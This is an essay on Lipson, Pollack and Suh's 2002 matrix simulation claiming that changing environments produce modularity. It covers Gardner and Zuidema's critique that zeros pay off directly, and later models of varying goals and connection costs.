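# Lipson, Pollack and Suh's "On the Origin of Modular Variation" (2002): Do Changing Environments Produce Modular Systems?

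## The puzzle of modular organisms and the 2002 model

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules. A module is a functional part that is relatively separable from the structure around it, such as an organelle in a cell, a limb on a fruit fly, or the carburetor in an older car. Living things have modules at every scale. In *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) review evidence of them in proteins, metabolic networks, animal body plans and food webs, and add that biologists do not agree on exactly what counts as a module. A network researcher may look for groups of nodes with more links to each other than to other nodes, while a geneticist may look for genes that switch on together.

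It is harder to explain how modularity first arose than what it is good for. Lipson, Pollack and Suh, two engineers and a computer scientist, proposed an answer in *On the Origin of Modular Variation*, published in *Evolution* in August 2002. Using a small simulation, they argued that modularity arises spontaneously in evolving systems whose environment keeps changing, and that faster change produces more of it.

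### Why modules help, and why that does not explain them

Lipson and colleagues took it as known that modules are useful, and cited 1996 work by the biologist Günter Wagner for two benefits, robustness and evolvability. Robustness is the capacity to keep performing well when conditions change, without first adapting. Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation, and so to adapt. Robustness helps an organism as soon as conditions change, whereas an evolvable lineage may do badly at first and recover within a few generations.

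Modularity makes organisms more robust because a failure inside one module tends to stay there, as Lorenz and colleagues point out. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner (2010) explain that it also makes them more evolvable, because changes inside one module need not disturb the others and evolution can combine old modules into new functions. Pleiotropy, in which one gene or cause affects several traits, hinders this kind of independent change. If the mutation that improves a bird's beak also shortens its wings, selection cannot use it to improve the beak without making the wings worse. Modular organisms still have pleiotropy, but mostly among traits that serve the same function.

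The best-known illustration is a parable that Herbert Simon published in 1962. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers often phone them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora makes stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so a call makes him lose only the subassembly he is working on. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus would then finish a watch without interruption about once in 23,000 attempts, while Hora would finish a subassembly of ten parts about nine times in ten.

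But Hora could plan for interruptions because the phone had interrupted him before and he expected it to ring again. Natural selection involves no planning. Organisms that reproduce well under present conditions leave more offspring, and making some future adaptation easier does not give a structure any advantage now.

Modular designs may even be at a disadvantage. According to Lorenz and colleagues, only a tiny fraction of the possible solutions to a biological problem are modular, and the best solutions often are not. Engineers face the same trade-off. Two years after the simulation appeared, Lipson defined modularity in *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems* as "the structural localization of function". He gave the example of a carburetor, which a mechanic can swap for a newer type without changing the rest of the engine. Yet products with fewer separations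 often work better or cost less, because energy, material and information pass directly from part to part. Lipson thought integration is often better in the short term and modularity over longer periods, when adaptation comes to dominate. This is sensible advice for a car company, but it makes the biological puzzle harder, because selection on present performance ought, if anything, to reduce modularity.

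Draghi and Wagner (2008) describe the general worry as a conflict between selection for evolvability and the "apparent myopia of natural selection", but they do not think it is a paradox, because selection integrates information about the past. A lineage alive today has survived many changes of environment, and whatever helped it through earlier ones will help again if later ones are similar. How much selection can favor evolvability then depends on how well past environments predict future ones, which is an empirical question. That seems right, but someone still has to find conditions under which ordinary selection on present performance produces modules.

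Biologists have proposed several explanations for how modularity evolved. Günter Wagner suggested that selection often favours change in one part of an organism while keeping another part the same, which should favour patterns of development that let the first part change without the second. Other theories don't require modularity to be beneficial. If part of a network duplicates and the copies diverge, the network becomes more modular than before. Lorenz and colleagues allow that such neutral processes may explain how modules first appeared, but not how they survived against non-modular rivals that perform better. Lipson and colleagues found that the field lacked a quantitative model of how modularity might originally emerge, and they set out to supply one.

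### The model

An evolutionary simulation keeps a population of candidate solutions. The program scores every candidate, copies high scorers more often than low scorers, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats the process for many generations. If the programmer includes no reward for modules and they appear anyway, something in the scoring, the mutations or the sequence of tasks must have produced them.

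Lipson and colleagues wanted a "minimal substrate", meaning a candidate with as little in it as possible. A clear account of what they chose comes from two critics, who re-created the algorithm with Lipson's help. As Gardner and Zuidema (2003), in *Is Evolvability Involved in the Origin of Modular Variation?*, describe it, the environment is a list E of eight numbers, each −1 or +1. The organism is a matrix A, a grid of eight rows and eight columns whose entries are −1, 0 or +1. Multiplying the environment by the matrix gives P, a list of eight traits:

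P = AE, or for a single trait i, Pᵢ = Aᵢ₁E₁ + Aᵢ₂E₂ + … + Aᵢ₈E₈

Each row of A therefore determines one trait, and each column shows the effect of one feature of the environment. If the entry in row 3, column 5 is 0, the fifth feature has no effect on the third trait. If it is +1 or −1, the feature affects the trait, and the sign gives the direction.

Every trait is a whole number between −8 and 8. Fitness falls as the distance grows between the traits P and a target F, an arbitrary list of eight numbers that are each −1 or +1. Each environmental change flips the sign of one entry of E. Organisms that fitted the old environment may then miss the target, and the population has to adapt again. The experimenters vary how often these changes happen.

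The model is small, but it gives evolution a large space to search. An organism has 64 entries with three possible values each, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁰ organisms, while the eight two-valued entries of an environment allow only 256 environments.

An organism in this model is modular if its traits fall into groups that depend on separate features of the environment. Suppose the first four traits depend only on the first four features, and the last four traits only on the last four. The non-zero entries then sit in two square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, with zeros everywhere else. Each block is a module in the sense given above, a part that works independently of the rest. Two such blocks leave at least half of the 64 entries at zero, and four two-by-two blocks leave at least three quarters. At the extreme, each trait depends on one feature of its own, and seven eighths of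 the entries are zero.

Lipson and colleagues therefore took the "blockiness" of A as a measure of modularity, and used the zero fraction, the share of the matrix's entries that are zero, as its correlate. The zero fraction is easier to work with because it doesn't depend on the order of the rows and columns, whereas blocks may not be visible until the rows and columns are rearranged.

The count of zeros also has a baseline. The first matrices in a run are random, with −1, 0 and +1 equally common, and mutations supply the three values in the same proportions. With mutation alone, about a third of the entries, or roughly 21 of the 64, would be zero on average, however long the program ran. A zero fraction reliably above 1/3 is therefore a sign of selection, but it does not show what selection is favouring, and Gardner and Zuidema disagreed with the paper on that point.

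Engineers will recognize the matrix from axiomatic design, a theory developed by Nam Suh, the third author. In that theory, a matrix relates what a product must do to what its designer can set. If the matrix is diagonal, each requirement has its own setting, and the design is "uncoupled". If the matrix is full, every setting affects every requirement, and the design is "coupled". A basin with one hot tap and one cold tap is coupled, because turning either tap changes both the temperature and the flow. If the matrix is triangular, the designer can meet the requirements one at a time in the right order. Suh's first axiom is that designers should keep requirements independent. Lipson had worked with Suh on automating this kind of design, but the likeness between the two matrices does not prove that one came from the other. Suh's matrix helps a designer who already wants independence, whereas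 the simulation tests whether independence appears without anyone asking for it.

Lipson and colleagues also suggested a genetic use of the same mathematics, in which E stands for the genes instead of the environment and A describes how genes affect traits. A column of A with many non-zero entries then represents a highly pleiotropic gene. In the version they simulated, the columns correspond to environmental factors, so such a column represents a single factor that affects many traits at once.

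### A three-trait example

A smaller version with three traits shows why sparse, separated matrices might do well when the environment changes. Suppose the environment is E = (1, 1, 1) and the target is F = (1, 1, 1). One organism is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another is dense, with rows (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Every row in both matrices sums to 1, so both organisms match the target exactly and selection favors neither.

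If the first entry of E changes sign, so that E = (−1, 1, 1), the identity matrix gives the traits (−1, 1, 1). One trait is off by 2, and changing only the top left entry of the matrix, from 1 to −1, corrects it. The dense matrix gives (−1, −1, 3). All three traits are off by 2, and since each trait has its own row, at least three entries have to change.

In general, when feature j of the environment flips, a trait changes by exactly 2 if its entry in column j is non-zero, and otherwise does not change. If the organism fitted perfectly beforehand, the number of non-zero entries in the column equals both the number of traits that are now off target and the smallest number of repairs needed. An average column has a little over five non-zero entries in a random eight-by-eight matrix of the kind that starts a run, compared with one in the most modular matrix that can fit the target.

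A third organism, whose matrix has (1, 0, 0) for all three rows, shows the difference between having many zeros and being modular. This organism also fits the original environment perfectly, and its matrix has as many zeros as the identity matrix, but all three of its traits depend on the first feature of the environment. The table gives the number of traits off target after different changes to the original environment, which equals the number of matrix entries that need repair.

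| Matrix | Zeros (of 9) | First entry flips | Second entry flips | All three flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dense | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All traits on first feature | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The table shows two limits on what we can conclude from the simulation. The first and third organisms have the same zero fraction, although only the first divides into independent parts, so the zero fraction is correlated with modularity but can rise without it. The last column shows that if the whole environment reverses at once, every trait goes wrong in every organism, and the modular one has no advantage. Modularity helps only when the environment changes one feature at a time, as it did in Lipson and colleagues' simulation.

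Work on other models suggests a similar conclusion. Welch and Waxman, whose results Lorenz and colleagues summarise, studied organisms in which a mutation can affect only the traits within one module. These modules sped up adaptation when a single trait was badly adapted, but could slow it down when all traits were equally badly adapted.

The small example makes dense matrices look better in one respect than they do in the full model. A row of three non-zero entries can add up to 1, because three is odd. A row of eight non-zero entries always adds up to an even number, so in the full model a matrix with no zeros misses every target value by at least 1, whatever the environment. Zeros can therefore affect the score directly, apart from any effect they have on later adaptation.

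### What the simulation gave, and how the authors read it

Gardner and Zuidema report, without disputing it, that the zero fraction rose above 1/3 when the environment changed rapidly. Lipson and colleagues' main result is that the amount of modular separation is "logarithmically proportional to the rate of variation", so each tenfold increase in the rate adds the same amount of separation. Going from one change every hundred generations to one every ten would add as much as going from one every ten to one every generation. Each additional change therefore adds far more separation in a slowly changing environment than in a fast one.

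A relation like this can only hold over a middle range of rates. The logarithm of a rate falls without limit as the rate approaches zero, but a matrix's separation can only range from none to complete. As a description of a trend, the relation is still much more definite than the claim that variable environments favour modules, and later experiments can test it.

Lipson, Pollack and Suh explained why the rate matters by a "second order (delayed) pressure for decomposition for adaptability", a phrase Gardner and Zuidema quote. The first-order pressure favours traits that match the present target, and the identity matrix and the dense matrix of the example match it equally well. After a flip, descendants of the identity matrix need one lucky mutation to match the new target, while descendants of the dense matrix need three. The modular lineage is therefore likely to match it sooner, and it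 leaves more copies of itself, including the zeros in its matrix, before the other catches up. The pressure is delayed because separate traits are beneficial only after the environment has changed.

This account explains why the speed of change matters. If the environment flips rarely, even lineages that recover slowly have time to do so, and they spend most of their history as well adapted as lineages that recover quickly. If it flips often, populations spend much of their time recovering, so ease of recovery strongly affects which lineages last. The account also offers a way around the myopia problem, because selection does not have to favour a future benefit. It acts on recoveries that have already happened, in an environment where more changes of the same sort are coming, which is the condition Draghi and Wagner later described.

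This explanation is plausible, but the example also supports another. After the flip, the identity matrix had fewer entries to repair, which made it more evolvable. It was also more robust, losing less fitness because one trait was off target instead of three. That robustness is an immediate advantage, before any mutation occurs. Lipson and colleagues credited adaptability, but a rise in the fraction of zeros does not by itself show which advantage produced it.

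From the simulation, Lipson, Pollack and Suh predicted that modular architectures in nature should appear in correlation with high rates of environmental change. They extended a result about small matrices to living things because the effect needed no special chemistry or mechanism of development, so it might arise wherever variation and selection do. This supports the claim that changing environments could produce modularity, but finding out whether they did in any actual lineage would require comparisons, say between related organisms from steady and unsteady habitats. Those comparisons would have to measure change against generations, because the same run of wet and dry years is rapid change for an oak and very slow change for a bacterium.

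Engineers who design things with simulated evolution usually fix a criterion and let the program work towards it. Lipson and colleagues also recommended varying the criterion during the run, as a "weak and problem-independent method for inducing modularity". "Weak" here means that the method uses no knowledge about the particular problem. An engineer who wants a modular design would not need to know in advance where the boundaries between modules should fall, or even how to measure modularity. How the criterion varies turned out to matter too, and later experimenters had more success with goals that shared subgoals than with goals that varied at random.

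## Whether the simulation shows selection for modularity

In June 2003, Gardner and Zuidema published a comment on the simulation in *Evolution*. They admired the matrix formalism but rejected the conclusion for two independent reasons. They argued that the zero fraction, which the simulation uses to measure modularity, would rise even if modularity brought no benefit, and that modularity in this model cannot make adaptation easier.

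### Why zeros pay on their own

A trait in the model can range from −8 to 8, but every target is −1 or +1, close to the middle. Each zero in a row removes one term from the sum that makes up a trait, and sums with fewer terms tend to stay closer to 0. A row with many zeros therefore tends to produce a trait near its target, whether the target is −1 or +1.

In a random environment, a row with two non-zero entries produces a trait of −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the target is 1, the errors are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.5 when weighted by those probabilities. Gardner and Zuidema derive the whole distribution for any number of zeros, but the average alone is easier to calculate. The target is itself a random sign, so for a row with k non-zero entries, the trait minus the target is a sum of k + 1 random signs. The average error is therefore the average distance from the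 start of a random walk after k + 1 unit steps. This is about 2.46 for a row with no zeros, 1.88 with four, 1.5 with six, and 1 with seven or eight.

The last figure is a problem for the 2002 paper. A row of eight zeros gives a trait of 0 in every environment, so it always misses the target by exactly 1. A row with a single entry hits the target half the time and misses by 2 the other half, so its average error is also 1. If errors are squared before they are added, as in ordinary straight-line distance, the row of zeros does better, with a squared error of 1 against an average of 2. A matrix of all zeros would have the highest possible zero fraction, yet it would contain nothing anyone would call a module.

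Gardner and Zuidema attribute the surplus of zeros to canalization, the holding of a trait near one value despite environmental disturbance. To test this, they reran the algorithm with mutation switched off. They made 400 runs at each of five rates of change, each starting with 50 random matrices and lasting 20 generations. Without mutation, offspring are exact copies of their parents. Lineages can spread or die out but cannot evolve, so selection cannot be favoring the ability to evolve.

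The zero fraction still rose, averaging 0.359 when the environment changed fastest and 0.350 when it changed slowest, against an expected 0.333. At the fastest rate, 268 of the 400 runs ended above one third, and at the slowest, 228 did. The first result would occur by chance about five times in a trillion, and the second about three times in a thousand.

These effects are small, between one and two extra zeros in a matrix of 64 entries. But selection could choose only among the 50 starting matrices, and even the emptiest of 50 random matrices has roughly 30 zeros, a fraction of about 0.47. In the full simulation, mutation keeps adding new zeros. Gardner and Zuidema give no zero fractions for runs with mutation, so their test shows that a direct advantage exists but not how much of the 2002 result it explains.

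It also leaves open how separation depends on the rate of change. The main claim of Lipson and colleagues was that separation grows with the logarithm of the rate, but the zero fraction hardly changed between the second-fastest rate and the slowest. The direct advantage could still produce such a trend once mutation is restored. In a slowly changing environment, most rows have time to reach their targets exactly, and extra zeros then give no advantage until the next change, whereas in a fast-changing one, rows never catch up and the averages above apply. The comment reports no run with a constant environment, which would have been a useful control because zero-rich rows start closer to their targets even if nothing ever changes.

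### Whether adaptability had anything to gain

Modules are supposed to help evolution by limiting pleiotropy, but Gardner and Zuidema point out that mutations in the simulated organisms are never pleiotropic. Each trait has its own row of the matrix, so changing an entry affects only that trait. For a given environment and target, evolution can therefore improve all eight traits independently, whether the matrix is dense or sparse. They conclude that greater evolvability can be "neither a cause nor an outcome" of the increase in zeros.

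A measure that Lipson proposed in 2004 supports them. He suggested measuring how much one parameter's effect on fitness depends on another's value, and treating parameters that depend on each other as a module. If fitness in the 2002 model is scored by summing squared errors, an entry's effect depends on the other entries in its row but not on those in other rows. Every organism then consists of the same eight modules, one per trait, however full its matrix is.

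Still, sparse matrices do recover from a change with fewer repairs, as the three-trait example showed. The following calculation, which is in neither paper, estimates the size of that advantage. Suppose a row with k non-zero entries fits its target perfectly, which requires k to be odd, and one of the eight environmental features then flips at random. The flip affects a non-zero entry with probability k/8, and if it does, the trait moves by 2. The expected error is therefore k/4. The table compares this error with the long-run error without repairs, for organisms whose rows all have the same number of non-zero entries.

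| Non-zero entries per row | Traits thrown off by one flip (average, of 8) | Error per trait just after the flip | Error per trait with no repairs, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.75 | 2.19 |

Sparse organisms lose less and have fewer traits to repair. A fitted row with one or three entries also beats the empty row, whose error is always 1, as long as repairs happen as fast as the flips. So the direct advantage of zeros doesn't fully explain the outcome in a population that can mutate. If it did, empty rows would do as well as rows with one entry. Anyone who reran the simulation could check this by counting them.

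Rows with more zeros need fewer repairs, but they are no easier to repair. Suppose the target is 1 and a flip has left the trait at −1. Each of the row's eight entries can mutate to two other values, so 16 changes are possible. An entry that pulls the trait down can mutate to 0 or to the opposite sign, and both help. A zero can help in one way, by taking the sign that pulls the trait up. A row with one non-zero entry has one entry pulling down and seven zeros, so nine mutations help. A row with seven non-zero entries has four pulling down and one zero, which also makes nine. If the flip has pushed the trait up to 3 instead, eleven mutations help, again regardless of how many zeros the row has.

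A damaged trait is therefore no easier to improve in a sparse organism than in a dense one. If anything, it is harder to repair fully in one step, since only one of the nine mutations does that in the sparse row, compared with four in the dense row. The other eight mutations in the sparse row leave the trait at 0, still 1 short, and seven of them fill in a zero, which makes the row less sparse. The sparse organism usually gets back to a full fit sooner because the flip did less damage.

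Whether this counts as evolvability depends on the definition. If evolvability means the capacity to produce useful heritable variation, the critics are right, because sparse organisms produce no more of it from the same starting error. Lipson and colleagues wrote of "adaptability". If that only means returning quickly to the target, sparse lineages are more adaptable, and the critics' "neither a cause nor an outcome" is too strong. Their advantage is still robustness, because it comes from losing less when the environment changes.

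### How far robustness rescues the result

Gardner and Zuidema concede that selection for robustness may have increased modularity, because the simulation changed one environmental feature at a time. They add that this pressure is quite different from selection for evolvability. Their test cannot separate selection for robustness from canalization, since both work without mutation.

Robustness of this kind is plausible in principle. Lorenz and colleagues describe another matrix model in which fitness depends on how reliably disturbances in a network die away. The evolving networks became modular and hierarchical as they became more stable.

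The concession may go further than it needed to for the 2002 model. When a randomly chosen feature flips, the average number of traits disturbed equals the number of non-zero entries divided by eight, however they are arranged. Eight entries disturb one trait on average whether they lie along the diagonal or are stacked in a single column, like those of the third organism in the three-trait example. The diagonal organism has one trait wrong after every flip, while the stacked one has all eight wrong after one flip in eight. Selection will favour the diagonal only if fitness falls with distance in a way that makes rare large losses worse than frequent small ones. Otherwise robustness favours having few connections, whether or not they are separate.

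The missing evidence would have been easy to collect. One could shuffle the entries of each evolved matrix, keeping the number of zeros the same, and check whether the evolved matrices fall into blocks more often than the shuffled ones. Without a comparison like this, a count of zeros cannot show selection for modularity itself.

Lipson, Pollack and Suh do not appear to have published a reply to the comment, and the issue that carried it contains none. Lipson's 2004 paper does not mention the dispute, but it advises researchers to avoid test problems with "an inherent modular or hierarchical reward" and to let modularity emerge from the search itself. That is good advice, and a target range that rewards zeros directly comes close to violating it. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) lists robustness to environmental disturbance as a separate hypothesis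 from selection for evolvability. It cites neither the 2002 paper nor the comment.

### Genes in place of the environment

The objection about independent rows applies to the model as simulated, but Gardner and Zuidema note that the genetic version suggested in the original paper avoids it. They recommend letting both the genes, E, and the genetic architecture, A, evolve while the target F fluctuates.

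A mutation can now change E and alter several traits at once. Suppose an organism has the dense three-trait matrix from the earlier example, with all genes at 1 and all traits on target, and the first target changes from 1 to −1. Flipping the first gene corrects the first trait but throws the other two off by 2. Flipping either of the other genes also increases the total error, and no combination of gene values reaches the new target. An organism with the identity matrix only has to flip its first gene. Here modularity does make useful variation much easier to produce.

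However, A can mutate too. Each entry of A still affects only one trait, so the dense organism can overcome its disadvantage by changing its architecture. If architecture mutates as readily as genes do, modularity loses much of its advantage. The genotype version therefore needs architecture to change more slowly than genes.

*Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model*, a later paper by Draghi and Wagner, models an organism with two genes and two traits. Each gene is an arrow in the plane of the traits. The arrow's length is the gene's strength, and its direction determines how the gene's effect divides between the traits. Two arrows in the same direction can move the organism only along one line, while arrows at right angles can move it anywhere in the plane. When the optimum changed over time, wide angles between the arrows became common, and this bias grew stronger as mutations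 to direction became rarer than mutations to length.

Draghi and Wagner also ran the kind of test that the 2002 paper lacked. They put one mutant among 99 residents in a new environment, gave both types equal initial fitness, and allowed only the lengths to mutate. Mutants with arrows at right angles took over populations with parallel arrows about 61,000 times in a million trials. When the types were reversed, the parallel mutants took over about 8,800 times. The difference therefore comes from evolvability. In populations that started at the optimum and stayed in a constant environment, the angle did not evolve.

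Wide angles alone do not show modularity in the sense used here, because each gene may still affect both traits. The arrows lined up with the traits, so that each gene affected mainly one trait, only when the optimum changed for one trait at a time.

In *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* (2023), do O and Whitlock come closest to what the critics recommended. Their traits follow the same equation as the 2002 model, with genes multiplied by a matrix of contributions, but all the values are continuous. The genes and the matrix both evolve, and each matrix entry mutates at a quarter of the rate of a gene. They simulated populations of 1,000 whose optima shifted every ten generations. When the optima moved together within blocks of traits but independently between blocks, genetic covariance (the tendency of traits to vary together for genetic reasons) became about six times higher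 within blocks than between them. They warn that such ratios are noisy.

To test whether this helped later adaptation, do O and Whitlock froze each population's matrix after 5,000 generations and let only the genes evolve for 2,000 more. Populations generally reached higher fitness under the pattern of change in which their matrix had evolved. This supports the link Lipson and colleagues proposed between changing environments, modularity and evolvability, but the modules formed differently. They came from stronger shared effects inside each block, whereas Lipson and colleagues had looked for a growing number of zeros. Covariance between blocks was no lower than in populations whose optima all moved independently.

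## Later models: shared subgoals and the cost of connections

The changes in do O and Whitlock's simulations followed a pattern, unlike the arbitrary flips of the 2002 model. Kashtan and Alon had already tried something similar in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They switched repeatedly between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways, and called these modularly varying goals (MVG).

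### Goals made of the same parts

In one experiment they evolved circuits of NAND gates, which output "false" only when both inputs are true. The circuits had four inputs, x, y, w and z. One goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR is true if exactly one input is true. The other goal kept both XORs but replaced AND with OR. They switched between the two goals every 20 generations.

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) shows typical results. With the AND goal held constant, evolution produced a compact circuit of ten gates with no clear division into parts. With alternating goals, it produced a circuit of eleven gates in three modules: one for each XOR, and one that a few mutations could rewire from AND to OR. The constant goal splits into subgoals as neatly as the alternating ones do, so a modular task was not enough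 to produce a modular circuit.

The other experiment evolved small neural networks that read a "retina" of four by two pixels. Certain patterns in each half counted as an object. The goal alternated between reporting whether both halves contained an object (left AND right) and whether at least one did (left OR right). Again, alternating goals produced modular networks that adapted quickly after each switch, while a constant goal produced non-modular ones.

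The two goals require different answers whenever exactly one side has an object, so no network can satisfy both, and a population has to change after every switch. This makes the experiments a better test of evolvability than the 2002 model, where sparse organisms did well mainly because each environmental change harmed them less.

Kashtan and Alon based their measure of modularity on Q, which compares the links inside modules with the number expected by chance. For a given division of a network,

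Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the modules. L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside one module, and d is the number of link ends at that module's nodes. For example, two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in all. Each triangle has three links and seven link ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. A program searches for the division with the highest Q.

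Even a random network has some division that scores above zero, so Kashtan and Alon rescaled the measure:

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Here Qrand is the average score for randomized networks in which every node keeps its number of links, and Qmax is an estimate of the highest possible score. Unlike the 2002 count of zeros, the rescaled measure includes a comparison with randomized networks.

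### Why shared subgoals speed up evolution

Alternating goals also sped up evolution. Populations starting from random networks reached a goal in fewer generations if it kept switching with a related one than if it stayed the same. To explain this, Kashtan and colleagues used almost the same matrix equation as the 2002 model, with an input v in place of the environment. The entries of A can now take any value, and each has a small cost:

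fitness = constant − |Av − u|² − ε × (sum of the squared entries of A)

Here u is the desired output and ε is a small number. In their two-dimensional example, one goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1), and the other is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). If the first row of the matrix is (a, b), the first goal requires a + b = 1 and the second requires a − b = 1. The solutions to each equation form a line, and the two lines cross only at a = 1, b = 0. The same reasoning applies to the second row, so the only matrix that satisfies both goals is the identity matrix, which is modular.

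Under the first goal alone, evolution soon reaches the line a + b = 1 and then moves slowly along it. Every point on the line gives the right output, so only the small connection cost favors one over another. This cost is lowest at a = b = ½, where a² + b² is ½, compared with 1 where either a or b is zero. A constant goal therefore leads to a non-modular matrix over a time proportional to 1/ε.

When the goals alternate, the direction that is flat under one goal is the steepest under the other, so the population zigzags quickly towards the crossing point. In the formula above, with ε = 0.01 and very rapid switching, the slowest rate of approach rises from 0.02 to 2.02, about a hundredfold. In the logic-circuit simulations, the speedup was larger for harder goals. It grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a constant goal, so a goal that took 100 times as long had a speedup about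 25 times as large.

In the model, varying goals can also fail to produce modules. With three or more dimensions, two randomly chosen goals almost never share a solution, and a population that switches between them ends up satisfying neither. If the goals happen to share a non-modular solution, the population evolves quickly to that one. The speedup therefore comes from the shared solution, and modules appear only if that solution is modular. Modules also disappear if the goal stops varying, because a population that starts at the modular matrix evolves back to the lower-cost non-modular one.

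In the two-dimensional example, a population at the crossing point doesn't need to adapt when the goal changes, so its advantage is robustness. Kashtan and colleagues also tried pairs of goals whose modular solutions differed slightly. With these goals, populations became modular and moved between two similar matrices each time the goal changed, which is closer to what the circuits did.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, examined how far this ability to adapt extends by evolving logic circuits and simulated RNA molecules under varying goals. When the goal switched to a familiar one, these populations usually needed only one or two mutations to adapt, often within a single generation. Populations evolved under a constant goal took about a dozen times as many generations. The varying-goal populations also adapted quickly to new goals that combined familiar subgoals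 in new ways or included one new subgoal. On randomly chosen goals, they were as slow as the constant-goal populations, or slower. Past variation helped only when new goals resembled old ones, as Draghi and Wagner would expect.

Other simulations suggest that the form of change matters greatly. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* models hosts and parasites, with the whole target pattern of gene activity alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, or in a variant where only half the genes took part in the contest.

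### How the rate of change matters

Lipson and colleagues reported that modular separation increases with the logarithm of the rate of environmental change. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (2009), He, Sun and Deem studied instead how fast modularity grows. Individuals in their model are strings of 120 elements, which could represent the amino acids of a protein. A "structure" of 346 connections determines which elements interact, and the environment sets the strengths of these interactions at random. Each of 300 competing structures has its own population of 1,000 strings, which mutate and exchange blocks of ten elements, much as bacteria exchange genes.

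Modularity is the number of connections inside the twelve blocks. A random structure has about 22. Each environmental change redraws each interaction strength with probability p, which is the severity of the change. After 10,000 changes, the program keeps the 5% of structures whose strings had adapted best, on average, by the end of each environment.

Modularity grew at a rate roughly proportional to both the severity and the frequency of environmental change. It did not grow in a constant environment, or when strings could not exchange blocks. But part of the relation with frequency is built into this model. It selects among structures once every 10,000 environmental changes, so doubling the frequency of change also doubles how often it selects among them. It also selects structures directly for how well their populations adapt, whereas any such selection in the 2002 model had to arise indirectly.

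Modularity fell when the environment changed more often than once every five rounds. Successful variants take time to spread, so if the environment changes too quickly, a variant's success depends on its average performance over many environments. That average stays the same, which makes very fast change equivalent to a constant environment. In this model, random interaction strengths average to about zero, so populations have nothing to adapt to.

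Yet very fast switching still produces modules in the matrix model of Kashtan and colleagues. Populations there also respond to an average, but when two goals share a solution, their average peaks at that solution. Switching can be too fast when no single solution satisfies both goals. In the retina task, every network is right half the time on inputs where AND and OR disagree, so its response to those inputs doesn't affect its average score. For goals with slightly different modular solutions, Kashtan and colleagues found that a speedup requires each goal to last long enough for the population to move between the solutions, but not long enough for it to creep towards the non-modular optimum.

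In these later models, faster change can increase modularity over a middle range of rates, which agrees with the direction of the 2002 result. The models do not support the result's logarithmic form as a general law, because Parter and colleagues found similar results over a wide range of switching times, and the effect of the fastest rates depends on what successive environments share.

### A cost on connections

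By 2013, Lipson had co-authored a different explanation. Clune and colleagues used the retina task but kept the goal at left AND right for 25,000 generations. One treatment selected for performance alone, while the other also selected for low connection costs, measured as the sum of squared connection lengths. Performance mattered more, since cost affected selection only 25% of the time. They ran each treatment 50 times with populations of 1,000, then tested how quickly perfect networks adapted when the goal changed between AND and OR.

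| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

These scores use Q, so they are not comparable with the rescaled Qm of 2005. The connection cost produced modules without any change of goal, and the networks that evolved under it adapted about 20 times faster. Clune and colleagues concluded that modular networks evolve because sparse connections have a lower cost, and that they adapt faster as a result. Lipson, first author of the 2002 paper, had treated ease of adaptation as the reason modularity evolves, but in this account it is mainly a consequence of modularity.

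Clune and colleagues helped explain the result with a further search for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at both high and low modularity, so selection on performance alone does little to favor modular ones. But the high-performing networks with the lowest connection costs were modular.

The type of cost matters. The matrix model of Kashtan and colleagues also has a cost, yet it produces no modules under a constant goal. Because that cost squares each entry, two entries of ½ have a lower cost than a single entry of 1, which favors spreading an effect over many weak connections. A cost on the number of connections would favor the single entry. Clune and colleagues tried such a cost on the retina task and got much the same result as with a cost on connection length.

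A high Q can partly reflect sparseness, so Q may have the same weakness as the zero fraction. Connection costs increased Q even on a task with no separable parts, where the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Lower cost was also associated with higher Q in random networks, regardless of their performance. The retina results have better support, because separate nodes gave perfect answers for the left and right halves in 39% of the runs with a cost and in none of the runs without one.

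The large differences in the adaptation test may not come from network structure alone, because the connection cost stayed in force after the goal changed. The two groups therefore differed both in the networks they inherited and in the conditions under which they adapted. A test with the same selection pressures on both groups would show how much of the advantage came from structure.

When Clune and colleagues combined changing goals with a connection cost, modularity was higher than with either pressure alone. They suggest that the cost might act as a "bootstrapping process", producing the first modules, after which selection for evolvability could increase modularity further. This would help with the problem that selection cannot favor modules for speeding up adaptation until there are enough of them to do so. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* likewise treats sparseness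 as strengthening the effect of other mechanisms. In its model of gene networks, modularity increased more in sparser networks once selection favored two patterns of gene activity instead of one.

It is also uncertain how widely connection costs apply. Clune and colleagues found the strongest evidence for them in blood vessels and nervous systems, where longer connections take more material. The costs of extra interactions among genes or proteins are harder to establish. But it is just as uncertain how many natural environments change in a modular way, and whether they do so often enough to produce modularity.

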